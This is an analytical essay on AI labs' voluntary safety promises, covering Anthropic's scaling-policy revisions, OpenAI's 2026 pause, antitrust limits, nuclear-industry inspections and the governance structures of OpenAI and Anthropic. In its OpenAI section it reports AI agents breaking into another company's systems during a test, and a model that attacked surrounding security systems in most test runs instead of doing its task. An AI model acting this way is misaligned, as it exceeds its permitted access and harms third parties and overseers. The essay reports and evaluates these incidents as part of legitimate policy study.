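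A promise to pause AI development can help a company attract careful staff, reassure governments and encourage rivals to promise the same. The company gets most of these benefits as soon as people believe the promise, but it pays for the pause later. If pausing costs *G* and breaking the promise costs *R*, a company that cares only about money will keep its word only if *R* is greater than *G*. Suppose a six-week delay would cost such a company $0.8 billion in sales, while breaking the promise would cost it $0.3 billion in lost staff and goodwill. The company will break the promise, and anyone who knows both figures won't believe it when it's made.

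Outsiders have more reason to believe a company's promise to hold back if the promise has a clear trigger and someone other than the company decides when it has been reached. Breaking the promise must also have serious consequences for the company. But a company may regret making a strict promise if circumstances change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which were loosely based on American rules for handling dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and theft. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't meet the requirements in time.

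Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to warn early, with a sixfold margin, so that a model wouldn't reach the danger level between tests. If a model triggered a warning before the protections were ready, training had to stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

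The policy included an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. A footnote added that the dangers of other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under version 2.0, it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. The 2023 footnote had ruled out this marginal-risk argument. The company would still have to admit the overall danger and press the US government to act.

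In the same month, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval from three months to six. In May 2025 it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard had to cover, and it began applying that standard the same month. Anthropic was changing rules that it had to follow itself, though it had reasons for each change that an independent judge might have accepted.

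Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop most government hackers is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

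Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or if every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one competitor lacks strong safety measures, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. The April changes made clear that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it, and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) then narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic won't count that threshold as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other problems offset the gain, keeping overall progress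 constant. Anthropic also now promises to show completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

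The tests had also been less conclusive than Anthropic expected. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies could be finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

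Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published the same day. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not crossed them. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he didn't want its staff to work under that pressure.

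Any self-imposed penalty has a serious problem, because the people who decide whether it applies are the ones who would bear it. A driver who will lose their licence if they report their dizzy spells has a reason to decide that they only felt tired. Anthropic solved the problem by removing the penalty. It could instead have asked an outsider to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, but an outsider would have struggled with the same ambiguous tests.

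Karnofsky also argues that strict promises can direct effort to the wrong place. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of its models, and he worries that the company neglected more routine security. He thinks the policy worked best when it set a difficult but achievable goal. For example, it got many departments to cooperate on making the models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. In his view, most of the pressure came from the embarrassment of missing a public goal, and little from the threat of a pause.

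Karnofsky has a personal stake in the question. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and the proposals he worked on in 2023 already included exceptions for careless rivals, but it is a good reason to look for the opinion of someone with less to gain.

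Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, at first disliked the change but later came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a long report and releasing the model anyway may attract far less attention than breaking a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise it wouldn't keep.

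### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, so its defenders can say that it broke no promise. Many people had understood the policy differently. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought that people who break promises should be held accountable.

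Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risks at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had benefited from the promise. He said the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but agreed that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be, and said that this "reflected pretty poor judgement".

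The dispute matters for future promises because a damaged reputation was the only penalty for breaking this one. Once people stop believing a company, it has less to lose by breaking its word again. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent. Karnofsky would prefer people to judge each change on its merits, and he fears that companies will stop fixing bad policies if every revision looks dishonourable. He may be right, but a promise does little to restrain a company that can revise it without embarrassment.

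Mowshowitz also promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 may qualify. Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause nine months earlier, so a company can evidently hold back a model without such a promise. The promise could still have given rivals and governments advance notice to use in their own plans.

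### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he didn't expect such a policy to make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own. Six months later OpenAI appeared to do so. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's framework had committed it to pausing development of a model at the "Critical" level so it could work out further protections. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level.

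OpenAI was already dealing with a security incident in which its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. It stopped several kinds of work in response to the two events, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of this work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

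| What OpenAI stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A limited, safer method returned fairly quickly, and other work resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August |
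| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI said that the new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't publish a figure. It also accepted the risk of further interruptions. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

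The dates suggest that the framework didn't cause the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. In September OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the security incident. It had earlier told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident specifically, so its explanations aren't fully consistent.

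The framework is a more likely cause of the restrictions on Astra that began on 7 August. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI didn't stop development altogether, since it still allowed work on Astra that met the new security rules.

OpenAI's decision is still some evidence against Karnofsky's concern about incentives. The company judged its own model and chose the rating that would be most burdensome for it. It also acted when it couldn't rule out the danger, which is a better trigger than proof because it makes uncertainty a reason to be careful. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident, so carrying on as usual would have looked unusually bad. We can't tell from this episode whether the company would have rated Astra the same way without the accident, or whether it would accept a year-long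 pause.

How much the delay improved safety is also unclear. OpenAI built a test, based on the incident, that gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits this improvement to several long-running projects, so most of it might have happened without the pause.

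### How well companies keep their promises

Two companies are too few to show whether voluntary promises generally work. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their eight commitments to the US government, using a detailed rubric and only public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

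A company that scores zero may still have good security. Companies have a commercial reason to protect their models well, and good reasons not to tell thieves how they do it. The study measures how much of a promise outsiders can verify. This is useful to know because breaking a promise won't hurt a company's reputation if nobody can tell.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators, such as risk assessments and whistleblower protections, and a panel of independent experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

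Neither project can show that promises changed what companies did. A company that already intended to test its models loses nothing by promising to, and will then get a good score. A better study would compare each company's conduct before and after its promise, or with that of similar companies that promised nothing.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developers may neglect safety because none can trust the others to be careful. They wrote that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little by cooperating when others don't, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and all suffer when nobody is careful.

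A simple example shows how these factors work together. Suppose holding back is worth 10 to a developer if its rival does the same, and 2 if the rival races ahead. Racing is worth 8 if the rival holds back and 4 if both race. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above 50%. In this situation a believable promise can make both developers safer, because each wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

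Now suppose that racing past a rival that holds back is worth 12 instead of 8. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and trust no longer helps. Only a penalty of more than 2 for racing would change the decision. Karnofsky thinks at least some companies are in this position. He wrote that they are not far behind the leaders and would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a joint promise needs to include those companies and be enforced in some way.

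Developers have already made joint promises with no penalty for breaking them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Anthropic was one of them, and less than two years later it dropped its own promise to pause. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's policy, had warned in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

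By late 2026 the discussion had moved from safety thresholds to the speed of progress. Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI described its August pause as pacing. A pacing agreement could limit how much computing power each company uses for research, as in Gan's model of a race between three labs. Such a limit has a clearer trigger than a test for dangerous biology, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. But companies would still have to agree on the limit and open their data centres to inspection, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same chips.

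### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety together, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

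The plaintiffs would normally need evidence of an agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed a model without needing anyone's permission. The legal risk grows when one company makes its pause conditional on another's, although the example above shows that this condition makes a joint promise worth having.

A good safety argument may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers said that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Courts have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that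 reduced air pollution. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a way to develop that equipment. They settled without admitting the charge.

When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about AI in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make clear that developers may share test methods and warnings about attacks, since sharing these poses little threat to competition. An agreement on release dates is much harder to defend. If the government imposed a delay itself, the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything, and they are free to ask Congress together for such a law.

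### Lessons from nuclear power's mutual inspections

The American nuclear industry shows how far competitors can go in policing each other. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all the plants.

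INPO's teams include experienced staff from other companies. They spend days watching how a plant's workers do their jobs, then give its managers a confidential report and a grade. In the years that Rees studied, INPO also revealed the grades at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives. A chief executive with a bad grade had to face colleagues who knew that their own plants depended on that company doing better. The industry's insurer also used the grades, so a badly run plant could pay more for insurance.

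Embarrassment didn't always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it.

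Nuclear plants did become more reliable. Emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to one or two a year in the early 1990s. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO.

AI developers have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members share research and information about threats, but it wasn't set up to inspect and grade them. Turning it into an equivalent of INPO would be hard because the AI industry lacks several things that helped the nuclear industry.

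The most important difference is that nuclear companies had a regulator that could shut them down. An AI developer that ignored its colleagues' criticism would risk some embarrassment, but no American official could close its data centres as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant. Nuclear companies also needed a licence to operate, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could include every one of them. An American AI body would have no power over developers in China, and even a domestic company could refuse to join.

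Competition is another obstacle. Most American power companies in the 1980s didn't compete for customers, so they lost no customers by showing a neighbour how to run a plant better. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers watch its training runs could give away its most valuable secrets. However, INPO continued its work after many states opened their electricity markets, so competition doesn't rule out mutual inspection. AI developers could start by inspecting each other's security and testing procedures, which would reveal less about how they build their models.

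INPO's inspectors also had a good idea of what a well-run plant looked like, since many had worked in one or served on the navy's nuclear submarines. AI developers, by contrast, still disagree about what their own tests prove. They also have only a partial stake in each other's safety. A disaster at one company might lead to strict laws for all of them, but a smaller accident may only send that company's customers to its rivals.

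## Company structures meant to protect a mission from profit

A company's leaders can rewrite a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. Some AI founders have tried to make their commitments harder to undo by changing who chooses the leaders. They reason that directors will eventually put profit first if people who want profit can replace them, so somebody else should hold that power. Whether this works depends on who can overrule whom, and on what happens when the losing side refuses to accept the decision.

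### Alphabet and DeepMind

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors and the directors appoint the chief executive. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and on good information, so Google's parent company, Alphabet, could delay a dangerous model for a year and defend the delay as good for its long-term value.

Courts can overrule directors who openly put another goal ahead of shareholders. In 2010 a court in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, struck down a takeover defence at the classified-ads site Craigslist. Its founders had wanted to protect the site's community-minded culture from a profit-focused shareholder.

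Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own special shares that give them just over half the votes. Other investors therefore can't force the company to hurry or to be careful.

The London laboratory DeepMind tried to get some independence from its owner, Google. When Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, whose members Google never named. They then negotiated for years over a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

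DeepMind had little bargaining power because its founders had sold the company before securing its independence, and could then only ask for it. The company also lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its research teams.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

A public benefit corporation avoids the Craigslist problem, because its directors must balance profit against its public purpose. But hardly anyone can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the company. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Customers, employees and accident victims can't sue under this law.

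Shareholders who do sue will find it hard to win. The law protects directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved their decision. A board could give safety very little weight and still meet that standard.

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require two-thirds of shareholder votes for this, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough. Elon Musk's company xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up the status in 2024. The public learned of the change only when CNBC reported it more than a year later.

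Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* makes much the same criticism of the company's own legal form, explaining that the law permits directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to serve it.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must pursue its charitable purpose, and the state's attorney general can take them to court if they don't. If the nonprofit controls a business, the directors can dismiss the head of that business without asking the business's investors.

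OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's cap on investor returns would have spread the gains from an enormous success more widely, but it did little to make the company careful while pursuing it. Investors could keep returns of up to 100 times their investment, so they had the same reason as any other investor to want the next product quickly. The board was supposed to restrain the company. Most directors could not hold a financial stake, and OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before their profits.

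On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody seriously disputed their legal right to do this, but they soon had to take him back.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft made the threat believable by offering jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computers and held a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work itself. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt.

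OpenAI's directors could lawfully have kept Altman out, but they would have controlled an organisation that had very good models, almost no staff to improve them, and no computers except those owned by Microsoft. The staff might have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have decided that taking Altman back was less dangerous.

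The board also handled the dismissal badly. It told Microsoft only minutes in advance, gave employees almost no explanation and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A board with a successor ready and evidence it could publish might have kept more of the staff, so the episode doesn't prove that a nonprofit board will always lose.

People still disagree about why the board acted. The independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety procedures, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and then signed the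 employees' letter. He testified in 2025 that he had written a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

The board might have done better if the dispute had been over a dangerous model. Employees might have split more evenly if the directors had shown them test results and explained what could go wrong.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Its investors wanted a more conventional corporate structure, and in a $6.6 billion funding round that October they had negotiated the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

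The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, so OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. After talking to them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The final deal, in October 2025, gave each side part of what it wanted. Investors exchanged their capped returns for ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. Stokel-Walker writes that under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the agreement also requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

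The committee's power to hold back a single model is much clearer than the old board's power. Before 2025, directors who disliked a model could dismiss the chief executive, a step so drastic that they might never take it. Holding back one model may meet much less resistance, because nobody loses their job and employees have less reason to revolt.

The committee still needs members who will use its power. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. She worries about the overlap between the two boards, though it is not complete. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

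The foundation also has its own financial interest. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $13 billion that it could have given away. A director who wants to pay for medical research could sincerely see that as a reason to approve a profitable release.

In 2026, OpenAI's executives themselves decided to hold back models, and there is no public case of the committee stopping a release that the executives wanted. The clearest defence of the mission so far came from two state officials, who could block the restructuring and didn't depend on OpenAI for staff, money or computers.

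### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and chose a different structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the company's seven directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who own no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.

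*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the October 2026 prospectus divides votes among five kinds of shares.

| Share class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but together at most 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
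| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of three directors |
| T (a single share) | The trust | The election and removal of four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specific matters |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, so the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company but hold just over half the general vote. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven can decide how to cast the founders' share of the vote. If no majority agrees, that share follows the public's vote. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days.

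The founders choose three directors and the trust chooses four, so the trust should win any dispute over who runs the board. Its control over what the company does is much less direct. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. To stop a release, trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive, which could take longer than the release itself.

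The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic must tell the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. The trust's fourth director resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still vacant in October. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six remaining directors. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided a split vote about his own plans. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

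### How independent the trustees are

In October 2026, the trust's four members were Bernanke; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All are accomplished and have careers elsewhere, so none of them needs Anthropic's approval to make a living. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who can't judge a technical risk report themselves will depend on the company's staff or on outside experts to explain it.

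The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company, but banning trustees from owning shares does less to keep them disinterested if they can move straight into a senior job there. A waiting period of several years would help.

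Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have protected the mission or made the trust less likely to challenge the founders.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent, as John Morley and the other lawyers who worked on it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. The lawyers called this power a failsafe for shareholders and described the trust itself as a "modest experiment".

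Anthropic kept the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust private until it prepared to list its shares, which made the trust hard for critics to judge. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that shareholders could override the trustees. Anthropic later filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

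Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees will vote through Class E shares, which have no financial value. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes these shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Rijo reports that employees lose them if they join a competitor.

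A popular chief executive and loyal staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. At Anthropic, the same alliance would have a legal way to get what it wanted, by voting. The two sides could then settle a dispute without threatening to destroy the company, but it also means that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is weakest when the founders and their employees are making the same mistake.

The employees could also protect the trust. If they thought the founders were being reckless, they could refuse to support them, and the trustees' decision would stand. How much protection this provides depends on what employees know and whether they feel free to disagree.

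### What the November listing changed

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. Yet the prospectus states that the new shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, so they couldn't have removed Amodei for announcing a costly delay soon after the sale.

Shareholders can still sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and leaves employees poorer, and Anthropic, with its large computing bills, will care about both. Some shareholders can also apply pressure in other ways. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares and Broadcom about $1 billion, and both also supply or finance Anthropic's computing. A similar position gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a board seat.

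The listing also made Anthropic's purpose easier to enforce. Kahn reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, when a group of shareholders would have needed about $19 billion in shares to sue over the public benefit. Now they need $2 million, or about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November. A small pension fund or a campaigning charity could afford that. It would probably lose, but a lawsuit might force the company to reveal how it had made a decision.

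In other ways Anthropic has less outside oversight than most listed companies. Because the trust controls its board, Nasdaq doesn't require its nominating committee to be fully independent. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL, says the company used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

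Shortly before the listing, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and it may commit more as the company grows. The fund may do a lot of good with about $75 billion in shares, but Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as wholly owned by Anthropic, so it can't restrain the company. The OpenAI Foundation, which also holds a stake in its company, does control OpenAI.

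### Whether any structure has held

Lévesque (2026) compared the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The companies all claim to serve humanity but have different legal forms, so comparing them might show whether the form matters. Lévesque concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". AI is so expensive that every developer has to satisfy its funders.

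Good evidence supports the explanation. Google refused to let DeepMind become independent, and OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns when it needed more money. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, although the trust was already in place. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, wrote in 2024 that their experience had led them to believe a company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

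The word "any" is too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up sales by holding back models in 2026, though Anthropic announced its delay after Lévesque's study came out. These decisions may have served the companies' long-term interests, but if every costly act of caution counts as hidden self-interest, no evidence could contradict the claim.

The same delays support a narrower version of this claim. Google also restricted a model, though its parent is an ordinary company with no trust or foundation above it. As far as the public knows, executives at all three companies made the decision and nobody overruled them. Legal structure can't explain much of their caution if companies with such different structures behaved so similarly.

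Three companies are far too few to show whether these structures protect a mission from profit. Each has its own founders, investors and products, so we can't separate the effect of the structure from everything else. A structure may also work without outsiders being able to tell, because a chief executive who expects the board to reject a reckless plan won't propose it, and there will be no rejection to observe.

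The best defence of these structures is that they have hardly had time to work. OpenAI's foundation has had its present powers for about a year. Anthropic's trust has been choosing directors for longer, but its appointees seem to have held a majority of seats for only a few weeks in 2026, between one director's arrival in April and another's resignation in May. Nobody knows what the trustees would do if a risk report alarmed them. This record is too short to justify either calling the structures failures or relying on them.

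### Companies that belong to foundations

Europe has much longer experience with companies under nonprofit control. In Denmark, foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. A founder who sets up such a foundation gives the shares away for good. The foundation has no owners, its directors must follow its charter, and a government agency supervises it.

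Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these foundations for decades. He and his colleagues found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, though many economists would expect them to do badly because nobody at the top gets rich from their success. In a 2018 study, *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, they also found that these companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer.

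Some of this may come from selection, since founders are more likely to give a foundation a healthy company than a failing one. But the results at least show that a company can compete for generations without profit-seeking investors in control.

The Danish foundations also keep their power after using it. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but holds about 77% of the votes, disagreed with the company's board about how many directors to replace. The chairman and six other directors agreed to leave, and no staff revolt brought them back. The foundation had its own money, and the company was profitable enough not to depend on a single investor like Microsoft.

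The foundation overruled Novo Nordisk's board because the company was losing the market for weight-loss drugs to an American rival, and the foundation wanted it to respond faster. A nonprofit owner can therefore overrule a board for the same reasons an impatient investor would.

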